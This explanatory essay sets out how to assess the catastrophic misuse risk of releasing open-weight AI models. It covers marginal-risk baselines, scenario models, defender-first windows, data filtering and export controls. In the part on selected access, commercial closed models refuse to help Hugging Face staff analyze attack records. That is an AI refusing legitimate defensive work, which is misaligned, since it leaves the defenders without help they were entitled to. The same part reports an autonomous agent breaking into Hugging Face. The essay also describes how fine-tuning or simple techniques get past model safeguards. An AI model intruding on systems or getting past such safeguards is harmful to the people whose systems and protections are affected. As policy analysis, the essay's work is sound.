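Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and 2026, and they said they had begun using AI years earlier. The group has built it into its fighting and daily work, so lack of interest is not what holds such groups back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will rely on ordinary commercial and open tools and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both findings are consistent with AI making common attacks somewhat more frequent or deadly. They are weak evidence about the rare group that would want a pandemic, since Boko Haram fights for territory where its own members live.

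The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) tries to work out in advance how such an attack would happen, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, said in an interview (Pazzanese 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*) that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He expects the model behind the attack to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

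That prediction excludes only well-protected closed models, so an attack could confirm it without showing that open release was the cause. The threshold is also far below the damage from a pandemic or a regional collapse. NotPetya did ten times that much damage without AI. An attack just above the threshold would help estimate the attempt rate, because it would show that someone willing had used a model successfully, but it would be little evidence of whether the same person could have killed millions.

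## How marginal-risk assessments treat rare catastrophes

Uplift trials measure what a model adds to one person's abilities. Marginal risk is the equivalent for society as a whole, the risk that a release adds beyond a stated baseline, such as search engines, textbooks or the models people already have. The comparison is sensible in principle, because restricting a chatbot protects nobody if a poisoner could learn as much from any library. It works best for frequent harms, which an assessor can count before and after a release, but an engineered pandemic offers no such counts.

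### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a widely cited method for assessing marginal risk. They adapted it from threat modeling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, with what resources and by what method.
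2. Estimate the existing risk, without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical and legal.
4. Collect evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the existing risk once the existing defenses have done their work.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, since defenses adapt and the models may help with that.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

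Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from phishing and disinformation to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could still be right, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased the danger.

They also tried the method on two threats. They found a considerable marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent, because anyone can adapt an open image model to a particular victim and run it on a phone. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used open models for this, and they thought AI helped defenders more. Under the sixth step, they wrote that this conclusion holds only if defenders keep better access to the best tools and the offense-defense balance does not change dramatically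 as models improve. Both conditions are now in doubt. A developer who publishes a strong model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day, unless some defenders had it earlier.

Kapoor and colleagues name three limits of their method. It cannot weigh the added risk of a release against its benefits or the downsides of not releasing. It covers only known kinds of risk, not "unknown unknowns". And it can show that developers and online platforms need to coordinate, but cannot ensure that they do. They also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over. They expected people to need other approaches to fill these gaps.

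### The steps applied to a pandemic

The table shows what a careful assessor might write about an engineered pandemic and how the assessment can still omit the worst outcome.

| Step | What the assessor might write | How the rare outcome gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A small group makes and releases a virus with a model's help | The assessor pictures an average novice, not an unusually skilled group |
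| Existing risk | No known case since genetic engineering began | "None so far" becomes a baseline of zero |
| Existing defenses | Laboratory rules, disease surveillance, vaccines | Nobody has tested them against such an attack |
| Marginal risk | Trials with novices found no significant effect | Missing evidence counts as low risk |
| Ease of defense | Scientists could design a new vaccine | The vaccine may come after most of the deaths |
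| Uncertainty | Nobody knows how many groups would try | The doubt appears in the text but does not change the conclusion |

The largest errors in marginal-risk assessments of rare catastrophes come from the baseline. If an assessor sets the existing risk at zero, the estimated risk stays zero no matter how much the model multiplies it. But by the rule of three, a record of roughly 50 years with no known cases is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly chance of almost 6 percent.

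Missing evidence causes a similar mistake. Kapoor and colleagues noted that the 2024 RAND and OpenAI studies had found no significant gain from chatbots, and that information might not be the main obstacle anyway. That was a fair reading at the time. But how far a null result should reassure anyone depends on the size of the trial. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model doubles the odds of success in the laboratory. A trial then finds no significant effect, but, like the Active Site trial, it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling. If the model does double the odds, a null result was 64 percent likely. If it has no effect, a null result was 95 percent likely, using the usual 5 percent threshold for false alarms. So the chance of a doubling is now:

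(0.20 × 0.64) ÷ (0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 14%

The result should lower the assessor's estimate from 20 to 14 percent. If the assessor writes "no evidence of marginal risk," readers will probably infer a figure much closer to zero.

The method also does not have the assessor multiply the probability of a harm by its size. Suppose a model increases phishing losses of $1 billion a year by 10 percent, and also increases the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people by 10 percent, from 1 in 1,000 to 1.1 in 1,000. Both are "a 10 percent marginal risk," but the first adds $100 million in losses a year and the second adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. An assessor could easily add the multiplication as a seventh step, but would need the probability, which the second step does not provide.

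### Comparing each model with the last one

Kapoor and colleagues leave the baseline to the assessor. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, describes two main choices. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The reviewers found that developers did not consistently say which they used. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable.

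Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 0.1 percent before AI and that each release raises the current chance by a tenth. The risk then compounds with each release.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 0.11% |
| Fifth | 10% | 61% | 0.16% |
| Tenth | 10% | 159% | 0.26% |
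| Twentieth | 10% | 573% | 0.67% |

If each release raises the risk by 10 percent, ten releases multiply it by 1.1 to the power of 10, or about 2.6. An assessor who compares each release with a baseline that includes earlier models sees only a 10 percent increase each time.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, rejects marginal risk as a standard for dangerous AI, partly because developers can get any increase in risk accepted by taking smaller steps. A single release that raised the risk by 159 percent would alarm people, but ten releases that each raise it by 10 percent have the same total effect without any of them standing out. The risk grows faster when several developers do this at once. If ten companies each raise it by 1 percent a month, it more than triples in a year. Krueger also objects on moral grounds that a laboratory so careless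 that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic does not become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless.

The compounding argument assumes that every release adds risk. Attackers may use only the best model they can get, in which case a new model that is no better than existing ones adds almost none. Withholding it would do little to reduce risk, and a post-AI baseline is good at showing this. But the total risk may still be far too high, and an assessor who looks only at the risk added by the latest release has no reason to check.

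The baseline can also move quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from four months earlier. The baseline must match the question being asked. When AISI and CAISI rated Kimi K3 well below the best closed models, they showed how far it trailed the frontier. Measuring what its release would add for criminals requires comparing it with the models criminals could already use without restrictions, including earlier open ones.

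### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will respond as their models become more dangerous. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the research organization GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of these frameworks refer to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

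OpenAI's policy let it relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided the overall risk did not rise meaningfully. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from October 2024 the company could consider this whenever a competitor passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Meta's threshold was the most permissive about catastrophes. It counted a model as critical only if a specified catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. Under a literal reading, if two developers publish equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because an attacker could have used the other.

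The companies' reasoning has some force, since costly safeguards do little if attackers can use another model. Williams and colleagues reply that this holds only under conditions that often aren't met. Attackers must know that the more dangerous model exists and be able to switch to it easily, but a person used to a closed chatbot may struggle to run an open model. Having a second model must also give them no extra help, but two models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone. Companies also know little about each other's safeguards and have a commercial reason to underestimate them.

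Even with perfect information, marginal-risk assessment could let the least careful developer set the standard for everybody. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline cut safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people. They find a partial precedent in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that many already study adds less risk than the first, but governments supervise such laboratories strictly. European transport rules also use comparisons, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so repeated approvals cannot make systems gradually more dangerous.

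### The case for comparing

Williams and colleagues support marginal risk in general, for a reason that applies with special force to catastrophes. The absolute risk of an event that has never happened is very hard to estimate, but people can still make useful comparisons. Suppose a release multiplies the yearly chance of a pandemic by r, the chance beforehand was h, and the pandemic would kill D people. Then:

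added expected deaths per year = (r − 1) × h × D

Experiments may help an assessor estimate r, but they provide little information about h, and the answer depends entirely on h. The table assumes that r is 1.5 and D is 10 million.

| Yearly chance before the release (h) | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50,000 |

An assessor who knows only r can rank two models or check whether a safeguard helps, and a developer can act on those comparisons without settling how likely pandemics are. But the assessor can't tell from r whether a release is acceptable, because the same r could correspond to 50 deaths a year or 50,000. Even r is uncertain, since laboratory trials measure skill and not the number of people who would attempt an attack.

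The drift problem is easier to fix than this one. An assessor can report two comparisons, one with the models already available and one with a fixed date before their release. The first gives the likely effect of withholding the model, and the second tracks how far total risk has moved. Similarly, the reviewers of developers' policies recommend that developers name their baseline, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

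### What governments did with the idea

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared the marginal risks and benefits of open weights and found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. The agency wrote in *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, a part of its report, that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the risks or the benefits were greater. It could not determine, for example, how much open weights make it easier to produce and use biological, chemical or nuclear materials. It also cited a comment from Johns Hopkins University, which did not ask for export controls on open models at that point but thought the biological risks were grave enough for the government to prepare such controls.

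NTIA's choice to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them makes sense if warning signs appear before the worst harm. They almost certainly would for fraud, but the first unmistakable sign that someone had misused a model to cause a pandemic could be the pandemic itself. The agency's advice to monitor capabilities partly addresses this problem, provided that somebody decides in advance which capability would be too dangerous.

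In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release, and on 4 August officials showed AI companies the resulting framework. The White House did not publish it, so public knowledge of it comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it provides for a 30-day review and applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Three people also told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, that open models were exempt. Officials told companies that they might include open models later, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and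 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed its coverage among the things outsiders could not establish.

The exemption is defensible on a post-AI baseline, because open models trail the best closed ones and testing the frontier first covers the newest dangers. Chinese developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Moonshot's or Alibaba's models. But testing before release matters more for an open model, because the developer of a closed model can still restrict it afterwards. If the reports are right, American open-weight developers who could have taken part are left out of testing before release, the only stage at which a test could change the outcome.

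### Quantitative scenario models

Other methods are meant to estimate the missing probability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) developed one at SaferAI, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and tried it on cyberattacks. They break an attack into a chain of events and estimate how many groups would attempt it, how often each would try in a year, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a success would do. Experts estimate these first without AI, then again for an imagined model that can solve test problems up to a given difficulty. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce results such as "with a model that scores above X, we are 90 percent confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

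This method puts severity back into the calculation and lets other people check each figure. When Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave a security expert to review, the expert objected to all three. However, assessing a single scenario this way can take specialists up to a month of part-time work.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their approach handles rare catastrophes poorly. They narrowed down 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method partly by favoring those that had been common in the past, which they consider reasonable for a forecast of the next twelve months. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, not how much losses vary between attacks, so the approach probably underestimates the total when losses are heavy-tailed. They recommend modeling the extreme cases separately.

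Their model also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attempts, although more people would probably try an attack if it became easier. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, 10 groups try and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. In the other, 100 groups try and each has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.01 in the first future and 1 in the second, which averages about 0.5. Multiplying the average number of groups, 55, by the average chance, 0.55 percent, gives only about 0.3. This misses two fifths of the risk because it doesn't account for more groups trying when each is more likely to succeed.

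### Imagined catastrophes and underwriting

A scenario model covers only the scenarios somebody put into it. Carpenter and colleagues sort all possible events into three categories: those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. They propose having one group write detailed catastrophe stories and insurance underwriters price them. Each round of writing moves some events from the third category into the second. An estimate based only on past events gives the second and third categories zero weight.

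Suppose, with invented numbers, that known kinds of AI incident happen four times a year and cost $1 billion each, for an expected loss of $4 billion a year. Writers then describe an attack that would cost $2 trillion, and underwriters give it a yearly chance of 1 in 200. That adds $10 billion, raising the expected loss to $14 billion, more than three times the earlier estimate. If the underwriters read the details and find that the attack needs an implausible run of luck, they might lower the chance to 1 in 100,000, which would add only $20 million.

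Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their mathematical model that the writers and underwriters should work independently. This presumably keeps people who have spent weeks on a story from also deciding how likely it is. They also want the stories to include causes and possible countermeasures, so that an underwriter has something to assess. The underwriter's estimate is the weak point. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and can count cases of it in a trial, but an underwriter pricing an AI-designed epidemic has no past claims to learn from. A vivid story may also make an event seem likelier than it is. Finally, the process doesn't reveal how many events the writers failed to imagine.

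### Worst-case capability tests

Testers can avoid estimating probabilities by asking what the most dangerous use of a model would be. The main example is OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as harmful as possible before publishing it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical biology, and that the best models came within five points of the estimated level of human experts. These results look reassuring if the baseline is the AI models that already exist, but alarming if it is the world before AI.

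Zhang criticizes testers for rarely specifying which attacker they have in mind. Tests that assume a lone amateur and tests that assume a funded team with two years to work can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker's skill, knowledge of the field, organization, equipment, money and time before they begin, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before they run it. Doing so would have settled in advance whether average novices or the rare trained user mattered more.

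A worst-case test also cannot prove a model safe. Zhang quotes Krueger telling the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic said that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state program build weapons of mass destruction. If testers can no longer rule out the worst case for any strong model, they cannot use the test to distinguish between those models, and a developer needs another way to choose.

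### Absolute limits

Instead of assessing marginal risk, a regulator can set a limit on total risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Murray and colleagues convert to once in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. This limit applies even if a competitor's aircraft is more dangerous.

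A fixed limit would stop the drift in the earlier table. If the limit were a yearly chance of 0.2 percent, the first seven releases would bring the risk to 0.195 percent, and the regulator would refuse the eighth.

Enforcing such a limit for pandemics would be much harder than in aviation. Engineers can test parts until they break, and airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, so regulators can eventually compare the limit with experience. Confirming by observation that the yearly chance of a pandemic is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without one. A regulator would have to rely on scenario models despite their weaknesses, and a developer could dispute any figure that led to a refusal.

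The limit would also treat developers unequally. The eighth release adds the same 10 percent as the first, but only its developer would be restricted. Refusing it would leave the risk at 0.195 percent, because nobody can withdraw the seven models already published.

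## Deciding on a release that cannot be undone

A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, but it cannot undo a release. Someone unsure about a release can therefore wait and try to learn whether the model is dangerous. Waiting deprives people of the model in the meantime, and it helps only if it leads to a better decision.

### The value of waiting

In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone this year can still build on it next year, but an owner who builds cannot bring the wilderness back. If better information is on the way, an owner who only compares building now with never building will build too often. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty". Economists call the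 advantage of keeping the choice open "option value".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model benefits society by 1 unit in each of two periods but has a 1 percent chance of enabling a catastrophe with a loss of D units. Testing during the first period would show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

publish now = 2 − 0.01 × D

wait, then publish only if the model is safe = 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

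Publishing now has a positive expected value if D is below 200, so a developer who compares it only with never publishing would publish. But waiting is better than publishing now if D is above 101.

| Loss D | Publish now | Wait and learn | Wait without learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 101 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.5 |
| 250 | −0.5 | 0.99 | −1.5 |

In the last column, the developer waits, learns nothing and publishes anyway. The result is always exactly 1 lower than publishing now, because the developer gives up a period of benefits and gets nothing for it. So if waiting teaches nothing, the developer should publish now if publication is worthwhile and never publish if it isn't.

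Imperfect tests may not justify a delay either. If testing would catch a dangerous model with probability s, waiting is better than publishing now when D exceeds 100/s + 1. The threshold is 126 if the tests catch 80 percent of dangerous models. Tests that catch only half never justify a delay in this example, because the threshold rises to 201, and when D is that high, publishing has a negative expected value even after the tests, so the best choice is never to publish.

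The value of delaying an open-weight release because of pandemic risk depends on what the developer could learn during the delay. The Active Site trial with novices took eight weeks, and a similar trial with a new model and more skilled participants could show whether the model helps them with the hardest laboratory steps. But no test shows how many people would try to start a pandemic, and a year without an attack while the model is closed is almost no evidence about that. Waiting is also pointless if the developer has already decided to release the weights regardless of the test results.

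Other developers can also reduce the value of waiting. If there is an even chance that another developer will publish an equally capable model by the end of the first period, the threshold rises from 101 to 201, because half the time the delay would not prevent the catastrophe. Each developer can use this argument to justify publishing early, and each early release strengthens the argument for the others.

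A developer gives up less by waiting if it first offers the model through its own servers. If hosted access yields 0.6 in the first period and the provider's safeguards prevent the catastrophe during that period, waiting is worth 0.6 + 0.99 = 1.59, which is better than immediate publication once D exceeds 41.

### Whom the delay holds back

The example treats society as a single decision-maker, but a delay affects different people differently. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the effects on three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, have the means to get a comparable model some other way. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organizations and volunteers who protect systems. Commey compares four policies:

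- controlled access, in which the developer keeps the weights and decides who can use the model
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the model for a time before the developer publishes it
- immediate open release with default safeguards
- immediate open release with minimal restrictions

The calculation starts with how long each group needs to find a substitute while the developer withholds the model. An adversary might steal the weights, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of having one by time t is

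1 − e^(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ. Publishing gives everybody the model at once, so it adds the most for people who would otherwise still be without one. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates and adds opportunistic attackers, whose rate Commey puts near zero.

| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute after a year | Gains access only through release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
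| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0 | very long | almost none | almost all |

Restriction therefore gives sophisticated adversaries better access than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. In that case, if the model is equally useful to both, releasing it adds more to the defenders' abilities. This is the strongest formal argument for open release in Commey's paper, but the result reverses when defenders find substitutes faster. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' abilities as to the defenders' after a year. Adversaries can also gain more from release despite finding substitutes faster, if the model is much more useful to them than to defenders.

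The last row of the table matters most for a pandemic. In Righetti's estimates, most of the added risk came from millions of science graduates who could not make a virus without AI coaching, and few of them could steal weights or buy access from smugglers. Defenders against a pandemic would also gain less from a published model than defenders in computer security do, because they would still have to make and distribute a vaccine.

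Commey then adds up the benefits and harms over time, counting later years for less, and subtracts a one-time loss:

welfare = discounted benefits − discounted harms − I

The term I is the expected loss from being unable to recall published weights. In arbitrary units, Commey sets it at 0.38 for release with safeguards, 0.52 for release with minimal restrictions and zero for controlled access. Commey also varied thirteen inputs across 2,048 combinations, first within the main ranges and then within wider ones. The last two columns of the next table show how often each policy came out best in each case.

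| Policy | Welfare at the starting values | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
| Open with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Open with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

Every policy is best under some assumptions. Controlled access does well when opportunistic misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Open release with safeguards does well when misuse is moderate and many independent defenders use the model well. Commey warns that the percentages are not probabilities, since they depend strongly on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

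Commey's calculation cannot settle how to treat a rare catastrophe, because it takes the expected irreversible loss, I, as an input. For release with safeguards, I starts at 0.38 and never exceeds 0.65 in the main ranges. If it rose to 1.2 and the other starting values stayed the same, permanent controlled access would be the best of the four policies. A 1 percent chance of a loss of 120 units would raise I that high. In the simpler version of the calculation, faster substitution can strengthen the case for release only up to a fixed limit, but the loss from a catastrophe has no limit. Someone who expects a large irreversible loss can therefore accept Commey's result about substitutes and still oppose release.

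The same equations can support an argument against restriction. If a hostile state already has a comparable model, withholding another one does not weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. Withholding is then worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse by others or a large enough irreversible loss.

### How far open models trail

Nobody has measured the rates in Commey's calculation directly. The closest figure is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

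The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which GLM-5.2 trailed by four months and DeepSeek V4-Pro by five. The upper figure comes from the simulated attack on a company network, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

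How far open models lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index from the research group Epoch AI to put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open models have trailed by about four months on average since January 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that on Z.ai's own tests the model was already slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 at finding flaws, 84.5 to 83.8, but trailed it by a wider margin at turning them into working attacks.

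The lag is roughly the time defenders have between the first appearance of an ability in a closed model and the release of a model with that ability that anyone can download. A short lag can leave them considerably less time to prepare. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than the one in the earlier tests and, unlike that one, no deliberately planted route for an attacker. If the lag holds, an open-weight model will be able to do the same by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautioned in its study of the lag that open models might not repeat the closed models' most recent jumps.

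The lag depends on developers continuing to publish strong open models, and it would grow if the leading ones agreed to wait. It also differs from the time an attacker needs, as Commey points out, since a state might steal a closed model on its first day and an amateur might never manage to run a large open one. AISI measured the lag only for hacking. Four to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws but, as the response to COVID-19 showed, too short to develop, test and distribute a new vaccine.

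### Defender-first windows

Defenders benefit from a head start only if they finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Suppose that they finish at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ. Commey gives the chance that a typical defender finishes in time as:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's rate of 0.95 a year for adversaries. The top row uses Commey's starting value for the defenders' speed, and the bottom row uses a much slower speed.

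| Average time a defender needs | Two-week window | Four months | Seven months | 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 9% | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| 2 years | 2% | 13% | 20% | 32% |

Even a 21-month window fails two times in three when defenders are slow. If they are fast, extending the window from seven months to 21 helps little, because by then the main danger is that adversaries have already found another model.

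These are the chances for a single defender, but attackers can often pick the least protected target. Even if adversaries find no substitute, a defender who needs 4.8 months on average has a 77 percent chance of finishing within seven months. The chance that ten such defenders, working independently, all finish by then is about 7 percent. This matters more for an attack on a shared system that fails if any part of it does than for fraud, where each defender who finishes prevents some losses.

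The best real example is Project Glasswing, in which defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, judge that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 brought similar abilities to open-weight models within about five months. The number of vulnerabilities found overstates the protection gained, because each one stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix.

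Open-weight developers have mostly left much shorter gaps, or none. OpenAI published the largest version of its early language model GPT-2 in 2019, 264 days after announcing it. Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI published the weights of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss on the day they announced each model. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights until 28 August because the model had become better at hacking than planned. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that trusted partners had limited access in the meantime. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI called this the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese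 laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The precedent is useful, but two weeks gave a typical defender about a 9 percent chance of finishing in time on the assumptions above.

A developer could end the window when defenders reach agreed milestones instead of on a fixed date. The milestones Commey suggests are tested repairs, protected systems, and support for organizations that could not otherwise install the repairs. The window could last indefinitely if defenders are slow, so it would need a latest end date or somebody with the authority to extend it. Commey adds that without records of how quickly repairs reach users, nobody can tell a real head start from privileged access that never protected anyone.

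Selected access can also leave out people who need the model. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The company's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial closed models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines, examining more than 17,000 recorded events. Supporters of open release can fairly cite this case, but Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself, and a developer could supply one to vetted responders without publishing it.

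### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, its October 2026 model, by removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The last column, added here, is the chance that an attacker with three such flaws could exploit at least one, if success with each is independent.

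| Model | Tasks solved | At least one success with three flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 33.3% | 70% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as published | 81% | 99.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% | 99.9% |

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. This helps a defender who loses a little with each successful attack, but hardly helps one who cannot tolerate a single break-in. The rest of the model's training raised its score far more than the filtering lowered it. Still, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so by this measure Moonshot did not raise the highest level of hacking ability available in a downloadable model.

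Hacking is probably one of the hardest skills to filter out, because a model that writes and repairs programs well has already learned most of what it needs to attack them. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a demanding programming test, less than a point behind Claude Opus 5.5. Knowledge about particular pathogens is easier to separate from ordinary biology, which may be why filtering did well in several of the biological studies that Casper and colleagues reviewed. The modest result with Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence against filtering for pandemics. An attacker could still supply the missing documents or retrain the model on them, but would first have to find them and recognize which ones were right.

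### Making safeguards hard to remove

Researchers measure tamper resistance by how much retraining a safeguard withstands before the dangerous ability returns. Ordinary refusal training can fail after a few steps. The best public result is from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered the training data of models with about 7 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biological threat material. This was a large advance, but that much retraining costs perhaps a few hundred dollars for a model of this size.

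The protection also weakens with time, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. If the cost of the same amount of retraining falls fourfold a year, a safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to remove after three years must cost 4 × 4 × 4 × $10,000 = $640,000 to remove today. If the cost falls only 1.4 times a year, about $27,000 is enough. Larger models cost more to retrain, but there seem to be no published measurements of whether they also need more rounds of retraining. A safeguard also can't cost an attacker more than training an equivalent model from scratch, and that cost is falling too.

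Weak safeguards still deter some people. Commey initially assumes that safeguards prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13 percent less effective. Under those assumptions, release with safeguards does much better than release without them. But Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. Someone prepared to spend months on a biological weapon is also unlikely to give up after a refusal. Removable safeguards are therefore better protection against common misuse than against a determined attacker who needs to succeed only once.

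### Export controls

Governments can restrict closed models quickly. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). The order was clumsy, but it cut off access at once, which would have been impossible if the weights had already been public.

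A government could instead require a license before publication. A US rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of model weights, but it excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. That May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply. Even a stricter US rule would not bind developers in China. Commey notes that Chinese rules are no substitute, because they regulate public AI services within China and cannot recall copies abroad.

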